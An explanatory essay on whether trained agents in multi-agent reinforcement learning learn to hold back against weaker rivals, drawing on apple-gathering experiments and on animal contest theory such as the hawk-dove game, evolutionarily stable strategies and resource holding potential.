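# Whether restraint toward weaker parties emerges in multi-agent training

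## What counts as restraint, and what multi-agent training is

In multi-agent training, several programs, called agents, act in a shared environment, and each learns to repeat whatever has earned it reward. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes a small example in which two agents on a grid collected apples, each worth one point, from a patch that grew back after a delay. Each agent could also fire a beam, and two hits removed its rival from the game for a fixed number of steps. Hits earned no points, but removing the rival left the shooter alone with the apples.

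Now suppose that only one of the two agents has the beam. It can take every apple, and the other agent cannot stop it. Will training ever lead the armed agent to leave some apples for the other, and if so, under what conditions? Biologists have long asked a similar question about animals, which often do far less harm to rivals than they could. For AI, a further question is whether a habit of sparing weaker agents would carry over to people.

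### Restraint and its neighbours

Restraint means not taking something that one could take and would gain from at that moment. The weaker party is the side that would probably lose an all-out fight, or that can do little harm to the other. A contest is an encounter in which two parties want the same resource and each may fight or yield.

Philosophers have analyzed a similar idea, toleration. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone tolerates a thing when they judge it negatively, have the power to negate it, and deliberately refrain. Restraint involves a prospective gain instead of a negative judgment, and its definition depends less on motive. Cohen (2013), in *Toleration*, holds that a person who refrains out of laziness or fear is not tolerating, because toleration needs a principled reason. That would be hard to test in a trained agent. An experimenter can most directly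 observe what the agent did and what it stood to gain, so the definition of restraint uses those, and most of the work is ruling out other behavior that looks the same from outside.

Incapacity can look like restraint. An agent with no beam leaves its neighbour alone, but this is no evidence of whether it would attack if it had one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on toleration rightly notes that a powerless minority may still be tolerant, if it would not suppress others once it had the power. In software, this disposition is easy to test, since an experimenter can give the agent a beam and watch what it does.

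Indifference is holding back when there is nothing to gain. When Leibo and colleagues made the apples grow back so fast that one agent could not collect them all, even far-sighted agents, which lost nothing by leaving the rival alone, did not learn to attack.

In deference, the weaker side gives way, so the stronger never has to use force. *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rachum, Nakar and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "dominance relationship", from the study of animals, to describe stable deference, in which one of a pair regularly presses its claim and the other regularly yields. Such a pair hardly fights, but the dominant agent is not showing restraint, because it takes whatever is on offer.

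Deterrence needs numbers. Let the resource be worth V = 2, let the loser of an all-out fight pay C = 10, and let p be the stronger side's chance of winning. (V and C keep these values as the running example from here on.) If the weaker side fights back, the stronger side can expect

pV − (1 − p)C

from using force. At p = 0.7 that comes to 1.4 − 3 = −1.6, so an agent that holds back is only avoiding a bad bet. At p = 0.95 it comes to 1.9 − 0.5 = 1.4, and an agent that holds back is giving something up, which makes it restraint. These figures assume resistance. Against a rival that would simply yield, even the agent with p = 0.7 could have the full 2 for free, so one has to know what the weaker side would have done before calling anything deterrence.

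A case is harder to classify when the stronger agent spares a rival because it fears later reprisal. Attacking would benefit it now but hurt it later. Since the definition depends on the immediate gain, sparing the rival counts as restraint, but this kind of restraint should end once the weaker agent can no longer retaliate.

Some other cases strain the definition too. A fed predator that lets a gazelle walk past is indifferent if it has no use for the meat, because it gives nothing up. If it could store the carcass for tomorrow, the same behaviour would be restraint. A harder case is a herder who keeps goats alive for milk and later slaughter. He would be better fed if he killed a goat today, but he leaves it alone. This counts as restraint under the definition above, and it seems better to accept that than to add a requirement of good motives, although we can then infer little from his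 restraint about how the goat fares in the end.

A trained agent has behaved much like the herder. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) gave the beam to one agent out of twelve in a larger apple game. That agent kept the others out of a territory and then picked the apples there slowly enough for them to grow back. It showed restraint toward the apples but not toward the other agents.

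An agent may also fail to shoot because it never learned to aim, even when the beam works, a rival is in range and apples are scarce. Leibo and colleagues found that agents with larger neural networks attacked more, which they attributed to hitting a rival being harder than collecting apples. The smaller networks were therefore probably peaceful partly because they lacked skill. "Able to take" has to mean what the trained agent can do, whatever the rules of the game permit. An agent that can aim but has never learned what it gains from hitting a rival belongs in the same group. Perolat and colleagues report that their agents at first detected no benefit in the beam and quickly stopped using it, then took it up again when apples ran short. To check for these cases, researchers can train for longer, or with a larger network, and see whether the peace lasts.

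### The amount of fighting and the weaker side's share

How much fighting there is and how much the weaker side ends up with are different outcomes, and they can move in opposite directions. Perolat and colleagues measured them separately. Their peace score is the average number of agents in play, as opposed to sitting out a penalty, at each step. Their equality score compares every agent's total reward R with every other agent's:

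E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

where N is the number of agents. Equal totals give a score of 1. If one agent takes everything the score is 1/N, which for a pair is 0.5 and looks more respectable than it should. Researchers still use both measures, for instance in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026).

The peace score can be high even when a weak agent is treated very badly. For example, a weak agent that has learned to keep away from the apples avoids being fired at, but it also gets no apples.

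With the payoffs that Rachum and colleagues used, two agents that both escalate get −10 each. If one escalates and the other yields, they get 5 and −2, and if both yield, each gets 0. Neither agent is stronger than the other. If they cannot tell each other apart and both escalate with the same probability, neither can do better by switching only when that probability is 5/13. They then clash in about 15% of encounters, and each averages −0.77. If one instead becomes dominant, so that it always escalates and the other always yields, the clashes stop and the pair's combined payoff rises from −1.54 to 3 per encounter. An experimenter who counted only clashes would record an improvement, even though the subordinate's payoff falls from −0.77 to −2.

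### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, which are numbers the environment returns after each action according to rules the designer wrote. The agent's policy is the rule it has learned for choosing an action from what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. A reward in the next round counts d times as much as one in this round, a reward in the round after that counts d² times as much, and so on, where d is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A resource that yields 2 in every round is therefore worth 2 + 2d + 2d² + … = 2/(1 − d), which is 20 at d = 0.9 and 4 at d = 0.5. A low d thus favors using up the resource now, as when a herder eats a goat instead of keeping it.

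How the policy changes depends on the algorithm. Both apple-game studies used Q-learning, in which the agent keeps an estimate of each action's value in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes explores by acting at random. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action it took slightly toward the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action. In a simplified case with no next step, where each result moves the estimate a tenth of the way, an agent might start with estimates of 0 for both fighting and yielding. If it loses one fight, for a reward of −10, its estimate for fighting drops to −1. It would then need four wins in a row, at 2 each, to bring that estimate back above zero. Because yielding now has the higher estimate, the agent will fight only when it happens to explore, so one unlucky loss can make it look meek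 for a long time.

Most of the experiments on conflict between trained agents use independent learners, which each maximise their own reward and treat the others as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that this treatment is exact while the other agents' policies are fixed, but fails when they are also learning, because the environment then changes as the learner trains. An independent learner's reward does not include other agents' losses. If such an agent spares a weaker one, either training failed to maximise its reward or its own reward, now or later, explains the restraint.

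With several agents there may be no single best policy, because what is best for one depends on the rest. The usual reference point is a Nash equilibrium: a set of policies, one for each agent, at which no agent can do better by changing its own while the others keep theirs. The running example shows how to find one. Let the two sides be evenly matched (p = 0.5), and let two agents that both yield split the resource. The payoffs to one agent are then:

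| | The other fights | The other yields |
|---|---|---|
| **It fights** | −4 | 2 |
| **It yields** | 0 | 1 |

Yielding is better against a fighter (0 rather than −4), and fighting is better against a yielder (2 rather than 1). So it is an equilibrium for either agent to fight while the other yields. Peaceful sharing is not an equilibrium, because either agent could gain by fighting instead. An equilibrium need not be fair. Independent learners also have no general guarantee of reaching a Nash equilibrium, and some keep cycling, as Garrido-Merchán explains.

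### Why a zero-sum game leaves no room for restraint

In a zero-sum game, such as chess or Go, one side's gain equals the other's loss. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The running example is mixed-motive because the two payoffs total 2 if at least one side yields but −8 if both fight, so both sides have a reason to avoid a fight. If C is 0, the total is always 2, which makes the game strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game. Each side then gets a higher payoff by fighting, whatever the other does.

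In a zero-sum game, the stronger player may still hold back now to gain more later, as a chess player may decline a pawn. But the players' totals over the whole game still sum to zero, so whatever the stronger player gains by holding back, the weaker one loses. The stronger player could leave the weaker one better off only by accepting a lower total for itself, and training pushes that total up.

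The argument holds for two players, but *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) observes that a third player will typically give some pair a chance to cooperate, if only against the third. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) sampled 1,000 symmetric three-player zero-sum games. In 54% of them, one player with a fixed policy could put the other two in a dilemma where both would benefit from an alliance, but each had a motive to break it or a reason to fear that the other would.

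Many of the best-known game-playing AI agents, in chess, Go and two-player poker, were trained on two-player zero-sum games, so they had no occasion to learn restraint. But the vast majority of real strategic interactions are mixed-motive, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) states that mixed-motive test environments still get less systematic coverage than other kinds.

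### Evolution and training

Evolution also selects behaviour by its results, which is why the theory of animal contests is useful here. In some cases the link is exact. Biologists use the replicator equation to describe how a strategy spreads. In it, the strategy's share of the population grows at a rate equal to that share times the difference between the strategy's payoff and the average payoff. Garrido-Merchán describes a theorem that Börgers and Sarin proved in 1997 about a simple learning rule, which makes an action more likely in proportion to the payoff it brought. As the learning steps shrink toward zero, the probability of each action follows the replicator equation. For ordinary Q-learning, the match is only approximate.

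In the table above, if rivals fight one time in ten, fighting earns 1.4 on average and yielding earns 0.9, so fighting spreads. If rivals fight three times in ten, fighting earns 0.2 and yielding earns 0.7, so fighting declines. The same logic applies whether the change is in the number of fighters in a population or in the probability that a single policy fights.

The parallel with evolution has limits. In the simplest evolutionary models, an animal keeps the strategy it was born with, and a poor strategy dies out because its carriers leave fewer offspring. Multi-agent training repeatedly updates an agent's policy, often against the same few partners, so two agents can settle into an arrangement that holds only between them.

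Injury is the other big difference. An animal that survives a broken leg carries the injury into every later contest. In the game that Perolat and colleagues built, an agent hit by the beam came back after 25 steps with no points deducted, and the game reset after 1,000 steps. The agent lost only the apples it could have picked in the meantime. That loss may be small compared with the prize, nowhere near the five-to-one ratio of the running example, and agents trained under it have much less reason than animals to avoid a fight. As Garrido-Merchán notes, the level of aggression at which self-interested agents settle depends on the ratio of V to C, and in training the designer of the environment sets that ratio.

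## Why animals of equal strength fight by limited means

Rivals of the same species often fight without their most dangerous weapons. In many snake species, males wrestle and never use their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash and push antler against antler, but a buck does not strike when its opponent turns away and exposes its flank. The Arabian oryx has such long, backward-pointing horns that two males must kneel with their heads between their knees to fight. *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) opens with these cases because they are hard to reconcile with natural selection. The winner of a fight gains mates or territory and leaves more offspring, so one would expect selection to produce efficient weapons and animals that use them fully.

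The ethologist Konrad Lorenz described restrained fighting in a cichlid fish. Two males display side by side, then beat their tails, then grip each other by the mouth and pull, and either may back out at any stage. Sometimes one fish is ready to pull while the other is still displaying its side. The fish that is ready lunges at the other's unprotected flank but stops before its teeth touch. A reviewer in the London Review of Books, who retells the scene, thinks Lorenz probably exaggerated the importance of restrained fighting but accepts that it exists.

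### The good of the species

Lorenz thought animals fight by limited means because they behave for the good of the species, and a species is better off if its members do not maim each other. The biologist Julian Huxley had argued much the same in 1956. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) considered Huxley's view the most common one. On this view, animals seldom use dangerous weapons on their own kind because "it would militate against the survival of the species".

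Benefit to the species doesn't explain why animals fight by limited means, because an individual can gain by breaking the restraint. Suppose every male snake in a population wrestles, and each wins half its contests for a prize worth V = 2, for an average of 1 per contest. Then a male is born that bites. Its rivals flee, so it gains nearly 2 per contest, and its offspring inherit the tendency to bite. Biting spreads even if it leaves the whole population worse off, because the biter alone gets the extra matings while biters and wrestlers share the harm.

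Selection between groups could in principle reverse this, if groups of biters died out fast enough. Maynard Smith and Price thought this was likely to work only in rather special circumstances, too special to explain limited fighting in so many species. Relatedness can also favor restraint where rivals tend to be kin, since an aggressive animal may injure relatives that carry its own genes.

Biologists still lacked a reason why holding back should benefit the individual. George Price, an American working outside academic biology, supplied one in a long manuscript that he sent to *Nature*. He argued that an animal that retaliates makes escalation dangerous for its opponent. Sigmund (2005), in *John Maynard Smith and Evolutionary Game Theory*, recounts that Maynard Smith refereed the manuscript, advised Price to shorten it or publish it elsewhere, and later found that Price had done neither.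 The two then wrote the 1973 paper together. Price knew the Cold War literature on deterrence well, and Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, think it probably inspired his idea about retaliation. According to Grodwohl and Parker (2023), in *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, his main difficulty had been finding strategies that withstood small disturbances. The published paper did not fully solve this problem.

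### The 1973 simulation

Maynard Smith and Price looked for an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), a strategy that, once nearly everyone uses it, no rare alternative can beat. Write E(A, B) for the average payoff to an animal using A against one using B. Then I is an ESS if, for every alternative J, either

E(I, I) > E(J, I), or

E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

A rare mutant meets almost only I players, so its success at first depends on how it does against I. The other condition is a tie-breaker for mutants that do exactly as well against I as I does. Such a mutant can become common by chance until mutants start to meet each other, and I must then do better against mutants than they do against each other. Every ESS is a Nash equilibrium, but a Nash equilibrium that fails the tie-breaker is not an ESS. The animals need not work any of this out because, as Maynard Smith (1989)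 put it in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, "natural selection replaces reason".

In the simulation, two animals took turns. On each move an animal could fight conventionally, fight dangerously or retreat, and a dangerous move had a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent, which then always retreated. Maynard Smith and Price programmed five strategies:

- Mouse never fights dangerously and retreats at once from an opponent that does.
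- Hawk fights dangerously on every move until it is seriously injured or the opponent leaves.
- Bully attacks dangerously if it moves first or if the opponent has just been conventional. It turns conventional when the opponent hits back, and retreats when the opponent does so again.
- Retaliator fights conventionally but answers a dangerous move with one of its own.
- Prober-Retaliator behaves like Retaliator except that it tries a dangerous move 5% of the time. If the opponent hits back it returns to conventional fighting, and if not it keeps attacking.

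Animals using any of the five strategies had the same fighting ability, and none remembered earlier contests. An animal gained 60 points for winning and lost 100 for a serious injury. Each dangerous move that did not seriously injure the opponent left a scratch, and the opponent lost 2 points. An animal that escaped serious injury also gained up to 20 points for the time saved by a short contest. There were 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen possible pairings. The table gives the average payoff to the strategy on the left against the strategy at the top.

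| | Hawk | Bully | Prober-Retaliator | Retaliator | Mouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −19.5 | 74.6 | −18.9 | −18.1 | 80.0 |
| **Bully** | 4.9 | 41.5 | 11.2 | 11.9 | 80.0 |
| **Prober-Retaliator** | −20.1 | 59.4 | 21.9 | 26.9 | 56.7 |
| **Retaliator** | −22.3 | 57.1 | 23.1 | 29.0 | 29.0 |
| **Mouse** | 19.5 | 19.5 | 17.2 | 29.0 | 29.0 |

A strategy is stable if no other strategy does better against it than it does against itself. In a population of Hawks, a Hawk averages −19.5, because one of the two fighters always ends up seriously injured. A Mouse, which runs away, averages 19.5 against Hawks, and even a Bully averages 4.9, so Hawk is not stable. Mouse is not stable either, because Hawks and Bullies average 80 against it. In a population of Retaliators, the residents average 29.0, while a Hawk averages −18.1. Prober-Retaliator is almost stable, but Retaliator does slightly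 better against it. Maynard Smith and Price concluded that Retaliator was an ESS and that a population would come to consist mainly of Retaliators and Prober-Retaliators.

### How stable Retaliator really is

Mouse also scores 29.0 against Retaliator, because the two behave identically as long as nobody attacks. The tie-breaker is how well each scores against Mouse, and both score 29.0 there too. Retaliator is therefore not an ESS by the formal definition in the same paper. Schuster, Sigmund and colleagues (1981) reached the same conclusion in *Selfregulation of Behaviour in Animal Societies* by tracking how the shares of the strategies change over time. Mice can drift into a population of Retaliators because selection does not remove them, and once there are enough Mice, the aggressive strategies can return.

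According to the table, if a share m of the population are Mice and the rest are Retaliators, a Prober-Retaliator averages 56.7m + 26.9(1 − m). This exceeds the residents' 29.0 once m passes about 7%, so Prober-Retaliators can then invade. Maynard Smith and Price also gave the 7% figure. By the same arithmetic, Bullies can invade at about 25% Mice and Hawks at about 48%.

The outcome also depends on the starting population. With the published payoffs, a population of about 58% Hawks and 42% Bullies is also stable. Hawks and Bullies both average 20.4 in this population, while a Mouse would average 19.5, a Prober-Retaliator 13.6 and a Retaliator 11.4. About a third of all contests are between two Hawks and end in serious injury. Maynard Smith acknowledged in 1974 that a game may have more than one ESS, and that a population's initial make-up then determines which one it reaches.

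This violent state is fragile, though. Schuster and colleagues used simplified payoffs under which a Retaliator does exactly as well as a Hawk against Hawks and Bullies, which lets Retaliators enter the population. So the simulation served its main purpose of showing that limited fighting can persist under individual selection, but it did not show that limited fighting must win.

### The hawk-dove game

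Biologists now usually make the argument with a simpler model, the hawk-dove game. Many accounts credit the game to the 1973 paper, but Leimar and McNamara point out that this is not strictly correct. Grodwohl and Parker describe the game as a later, one-move simplification of the paper's simulation.

A hawk always fights all out, while a dove only displays and retreats from a hawk. When two hawks meet, each is equally likely to gain V or lose C, so each averages (V − C)/2. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets V and the dove gets 0. Two doves also win equally often, but neither is hurt, so each averages V/2. With V = 2 and C = 10, these payoffs are −4, 2, 0 and 1, as in the fight-or-yield table of the previous section.

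Let h be the share of hawks. On average,

hawk: h(V − C)/2 + (1 − h)V

dove: (1 − h)V/2

and the hawk's advantage, the difference between the two, comes to (V − hC)/2. It shrinks as hawks spread and reaches zero at h = V/C, which is 20% in the running example. Below that share hawks increase, and above it doves do.

The same 20% can also be the chance that each animal plays hawk. This mixed strategy is an ESS because it passes the tie-breaker. Every strategy averages 0.8 against it, but against a mutant that plays hawk with some other probability q, the mixed strategy averages 5(0.2 − q)² more than the mutant does against its own kind. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, concluded that contests between equals are likely to have a mixed ESS. Maynard Smith later recalled learning, after the 1973 paper was published, that Parker had already found dung flies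 mixing their behaviour much as the theory predicted.

At 20% hawks, two hawks meet in 4% of contests, and 64% of contests are displays between two doves. This limited fighting arises without any concern for the species, and it isn't the best outcome for the species. Each animal averages 0.8 per contest, compared with 1 if all were doves, and the difference is the average loss from injuries. But a population of doves could not last, because the first hawk to appear in it would earn 2 per contest.

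As long as the cost of injury, C, is larger than the value of the resource, V, raising C reduces the total harm, because fights become rarer faster than injuries become worse. The average loss per contestant is V²/(2C). With V = 2 and C = 4, half the population would be hawks and the average loss would be 0.5. If weapons became deadlier and C rose from 10 to 40, the share of hawks would fall from 20% to 5% and the average loss from 0.2 to 0.05.

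The payoff of V/2 for two doves is generous because it assumes that displaying does not reduce fitness. In his 1974 paper, Maynard Smith analysed contests in which neither side can injure the other, the one that persists longer wins, and both lose fitness as the contest goes on. No fixed limit on persistence is stable, because a rival willing to go on slightly longer would always win. At the ESS, limits vary unpredictably, and the chance that an animal will accept a fitness loss greater than x is e^(−x/V). An animal that gives up immediately neither loses nor gains fitness. Since every limit must do equally well at this equilibrium, the average payoff is zero, and the contestants' combined losses from displaying equal, on average, the full value of the prize. If two doves get 0 instead of V/2, the stable share of hawks rises to 2V/(V + C), which is a third in the running example.

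### When everyone plays hawk

If V is at least C, hawks do at least as well as doves however many hawks there are, and everyone ends up playing hawk. With V = 2 and C = 1, a population of hawks averages 0.5 per contest. They would average 1 if they all played dove, but a single dove among hawks gets nothing.

C measures how much future reproduction the loser forfeits through injury, which depends on how much it could still expect. In Maynard Smith and Price's simulation, retreating unhurt scored 0 points and serious injury scored −100, which fitted a species whose males get several chances to mate. If retreating also scored −100, as it might for an animal whose whole reproductive success depends on one fight, Hawk became the best strategy. Raising the injury penalty to 500, for a long-lived species with many chances to mate, favoured caution even more. Hawk also became stable if a single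 dangerous move had a 90% chance of causing serious injury, because whoever struck first would then usually win before the other could retaliate.

Leimar and McNamara think these life prospects matter most. Newly emerged honeybee queens fight to the death, even though they are probably relatives, because at most one can inherit the colony and the loser has no other prospect of reproducing. They do not think threats of retaliation keep most animal fights limited. The hawk-dove game partly supports this view, since it contains no retaliators and most of its contests are still peaceful. But in a population of doves, a hawk would never suffer C, however large it was.

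### Deterrence more than restraint

These animals can fight by limited means without any goodwill toward their rivals, as long as attacking harms the attacker badly enough and often enough. Most of the peace in the hawk-dove game is therefore not restraint in the sense used here. When 20% of the animals are hawks, a dove that attacked its next opponent could expect a payoff of 0.8, the same as it gets by displaying. It forgoes a gain only when the opponent turns out to be another dove.

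A Retaliator facing a Mouse comes closer to real restraint. It averages 29.0, while a Hawk would average 80.0 because the Mouse never fights back. But the Retaliator leaves the Mouse alone only because it never tests whether its opponent will fight. A Prober-Retaliator does, and averages 56.7. Probing becomes advantageous once Mice make up 7% of the population, and Maynard Smith and Price noted that any real population contains young, old, sick and injured animals that behave like Mice whatever their genes. A modest number of animals unable to fight back could be enough to favour rivals that probe for weakness.

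Beyond that, neither model can show how animals treat weaker parties, because both give every contestant the same chance of winning an all-out fight. Real rivals differ, and each can partly judge from the harmless stage of a contest how the other would do in a dangerous one. Maynard Smith and Price expected animals to use that information and escalate more readily against an opponent that had just shown itself to be inferior.

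## How a difference in strength changes the contest

In 1974 the biologist Geoff Parker introduced the term "resource holding power", which biologists now usually call "resource holding potential", for fighting ability, the capacity to win an all-out fight. Fighting ability is distinct from motivation. A starving animal may fight harder than a fed one for the same meal, but hunger doesn't make it stronger. Size and weapons contribute to fighting ability, and position can too. For example, a male dung fly already mounted on a female has a postural advantage over a male that tries to dislodge him.

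Allen (2017), in *Resource Holding Potential*, distinguishes an animal's absolute fighting ability from its ability relative to a given opponent. Relative ability determines p, the stronger side's chance of winning an all-out fight. *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game* (Hall, Porter and Dawkins, 2019) calculates p by dividing the stronger side's ability by the sum of both abilities. An animal with nine times its rival's ability would therefore win nine fights in ten.

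### The threshold

Maynard Smith and Parker added a difference in strength to the hawk-dove game. Both animals know which is stronger, and each can fight or yield. Each cell below lists the stronger animal's payoff first.

| | Weaker side fights | Weaker side yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Stronger side fights** | pV − (1 − p)C, (1 − p)V − pC | V, 0 |
| **Stronger side yields** | 0, V | V/2, V/2 |

Against a rival that yields, the stronger side always does better by fighting, since it gets V instead of V/2. Against a rival that fights back, attacking beats yielding only if pV − (1 − p)C is above zero, which means

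p > C/(V + C).

With V = 2 and C = 10, the threshold is 10/12, or about 0.83. Above it, the stronger side gains by fighting whatever the weaker side does. The weaker side's best reply is then to give up and get nothing, because resisting would bring it an average loss, which is 8.8 at p = 0.9.

Below the threshold, there are two stable outcomes. Either the stronger side fights and the weaker yields, or the weaker side fights and the stronger yields. In the second outcome, the stronger side yields because its average payoff from a fight would be negative (−1.6 at p = 0.7, for example). Maynard Smith and Parker called this outcome "paradoxical" and doubted that it occurs in nature, though they could not rule it out. It requires serious injuries, accurate knowledge of who is stronger, and a strength difference that predicts the winner poorly.

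A population would also have trouble reaching the outcome in which the strong yield to the weak. Suppose animals initially ignore strength and fight 20% of the time, as in the symmetric game, and the stronger animal wins a fight with probability p = 0.7. Yielding then averages 0.8 per contest. An animal that starts to fight whenever it is the stronger averages 1.28 in those contests, while one that fights whenever it is the weaker averages 0.32. Selection therefore pushes the population toward the outcome in which the strong fight and the weak yield.

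If the harm from injury is less than the value of the prize, both sides may fight. Maynard Smith and Parker found that this happens when p, the stronger side's chance of winning, is below V/(V + C), where V is the value of the prize and C is the harm from injury. With V = 2 and C = 1, the threshold is 0.67, so a weaker animal resists a slightly stronger rival but submits to a much stronger one.

### What it would take to deter the stronger side

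Turned around, the threshold gives the cost of losing that would make a stronger side think better of attacking a rival that is sure to resist:

C > Vp/(1 − p).

| p | Stronger side's payoff from a fight (V = 2, C = 10) | Weaker side's payoff | C needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −4 | −4 | 2 |
| 0.7 | −1.6 | −6.4 | 4.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | −8.8 | 18 |
| 0.99 | 1.88 | −9.88 | 198 |

The harm needed to deter an attacker rises steeply with its strength because a very strong attacker almost never loses. Under Hall and colleagues' conversion, p/(1 − p) is the ratio of the two fighting abilities, so an animal 99 times as able as its rival is deterred only if losing would do it harm worth more than 99 times the prize. At p = 1, when the attacker always wins, no harm is large enough. In the apple game described at the start, an agent is in that position when it alone has a beam.

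C in this formula is the stronger side's own loss, so the amount of harm to the weaker side does not affect whether the stronger side gains by attacking.

A wide gap in strength can therefore reduce fighting while leaving the weaker side with nothing. In the running example, equals fight in 4% of contests and get an average payoff of 0.8 each. If the two sides differ visibly in strength and the weaker one gives way, they never fight, and the stronger gets 2 while the weaker gets 0. An animal that is the stronger in half its contests then averages 1, which is more than it would get among equals, but an animal that is always the weaker gets nothing.

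In this outcome only the loser holds back, and that is not restraint in the sense used here, because the loser would not gain by fighting. For example, *Size-Dependent Agonistic Interaction Patterns in Juvenile Male Swimming Crabs (Portunus trituberculatus)* reports that the mildest encounters were most common when a very large crab met a small one, and that the smaller crabs were the ones that avoided their rivals and submitted.

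### Uncertainty about who is stronger

So far both animals have known p exactly. Uncertainty about p does not by itself make the stronger animal more careful in a single contest. The payoff from a fight rises linearly with p, so only the animal's average estimate of p matters. If it thinks p is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.99, the average is 0.845, which is above the threshold, so it should attack.

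Mistakes about relative strength matter more. Maynard Smith and Parker modelled a population with equal numbers of large and small animals, where a large one always beat a small one. Each animal judged whether its rival was larger, equal or smaller, and was wrong a third of the time, though it never mistook a larger rival for a smaller one. When the harm from an injury is five times the value of the prize, as in the running example, the stable strategy is to fight only rivals that look smaller. Two animals then fight only if they are the same size and each mistakes the other for smaller, which happens in one contest in 72.

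In this model, when the harm from injury is somewhat less than the value of the prize, fighting rivals that look equal also becomes stable. A third of the contests between large and small animals then turn into fights because the small animal mistakes its rival for an equal, and the small animal loses all of these fights.

An animal can do better by making others misjudge its size. Maynard Smith and Parker considered a mutant that looks one size larger than it is, perhaps because of a mane, but still behaves according to its true size. Such a mutant always spreads in a population of honest animals. It never ends up in a serious fight, because its rival retreats whenever it is willing to fight. Selection should then favour animals that see through the bluff, but an animal that challenges a bluffer risks a fight with a real equal. If seeing through a bluff helps as often as it hurts, the ability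 spreads only when C is less than twice V. In the running example, C is five times V, so bluffing could persist even though animals could have evolved to detect it.

Animals can also learn about their relative strength during the contest. Leimar and McNamara credit Parker with the argument that the harmless stage of a contest evolves because it lets animals do this. Maynard Smith and Parker worked through an example of a contest like two rams butting. The prize was worth 10, and losing successive rounds reduced an animal's payoff by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Neither animal knew at the start whether it was the stronger, but each knew how unequal the contest was. If the stronger won 95% of rounds or more, the stable strategy was to leave after losing the first round. At 85 to 90% it was to leave after the second loss, and at 70 to 80% after the third. Between exact equals, 28% left after one lost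 round and 72% carried on through four.

Parker and Rubenstein, in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* (1981), reached a similar conclusion. Selection favours short contests when fighting does a lot of harm relative to the value of the prize, when each round reveals a lot about fighting ability, and when the difference in ability is large. Assessment therefore does the most harm between near-equals. In a very unequal pair, it mainly lets the weaker animal find out sooner that it should leave.

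### When the weaker side has more at stake

The two sides need not value the prize equally. *Overestimating Resource Value and Its Effects on Fighting Decisions* gives the examples of a hungry animal facing a fed one, and of a territory holder that has spent time learning its ground facing an intruder that has not. Suppose the prize is worth W to the weaker side and still 2 to the stronger. The weaker side gains by fighting a determined attacker only if

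W > Cp/(1 − p),

which is 23 at p = 0.7 and 90 at p = 0.9.

The outcome then depends on the stronger side's threshold. At p = 0.7 the stronger side would lose 1.6 by fighting, so it does best not to fight a rival with that much at stake. At p = 0.9 it still gains 0.8 by fighting, so neither side backs down, and the weaker one loses nine times in ten. High stakes therefore protect the weaker side only when the gap in strength is modest, and when the gap is wide they lead it to fight where it would otherwise have submitted.

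In contests without injuries, where the more persistent side wins, having more at stake helps more directly. Maynard Smith and Parker showed that a population whose members ignored differences in stakes could evolve toward letting the side with more to gain win, but not toward the reverse. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) found, however, that such contests have a continuum of asymmetric equilibria, so the prediction is less clear-cut than Maynard Smith and Parker thought.

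### Animals with little future to lose

Some animals have little future reproduction to lose, which makes their C small. Enquist and Leimar, in *The evolution of fatal fighting* (1990), modelled fights that end when one contestant gives up or dies, and found that the balance between the value of the prize and the value of the future strongly affects the outcome. Cronin and Monnin (2010), in *Self-sacrifice in 'desperado' contests between relatives*, state the condition as

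F/V < 1 − r,

where F is the value of the future outside the contest and r is the relatedness of the rivals, from 0 for unrelated animals to 1 for clones. Fatal fighting can arise between unrelated rivals when the future is worth less than the prize. For full sisters among ants, with r = 0.75, the future must be worth less than a quarter of it.

Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, pointed out that giving way to the strong can leave some animals with nothing to lose by fighting. Suppose only the winners of contests reproduce and the smaller animal always yields. The smallest adult will then never reproduce, so it loses no offspring by dying in a fight, and even a small chance of winning is better than none. Grafen called this the desperado effect. In the running example at p = 0.9, a weaker animal gains by resisting once its remaining future is worth less than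 0.22.

Grafen called an asymmetry divisive if respecting it means that some animals will always lose from some point in their lives onward. Adult size can be divisive, and so can ownership of a long-lasting territory. Age is not divisive if the older animal wins, because a young animal that gives way can expect to win when it is older. If the younger animal won, old animals would have no reason to keep giving way.

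So the weak are least likely to simply give up where they are permanently excluded from something they cannot do without. The strong will not necessarily share, because a territory holder that gives way joins the excluded and so has strong reason to fight too. Grafen expected the costs of such contests to be roughly proportional to the number of dispossessed animals. He also warned that observers could miss the fighting, because an animal looking for a territory may test many owners and quickly leave the strong ones before it fights the weakest in earnest. Most of those encounters will look like peaceful deference.

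Desperation may help the weaker side more when the prize is small. A strong animal with a long future has a lot to lose in a fight over a single meal, and if C exceeds nine times V, it should give way to a desperate rival even at p = 0.9. Simulations in *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution* fit the idea that animals with more to protect are more careful. When death was the only cost of fighting, animals of all ranks fought less if a smaller part of their reproduction was at stake in contests. Top-ranked animals were probably avoiding a risk to the rest of their reproduction. But lower-ranked animals became even more cautious, so they did not gain the upper hand.

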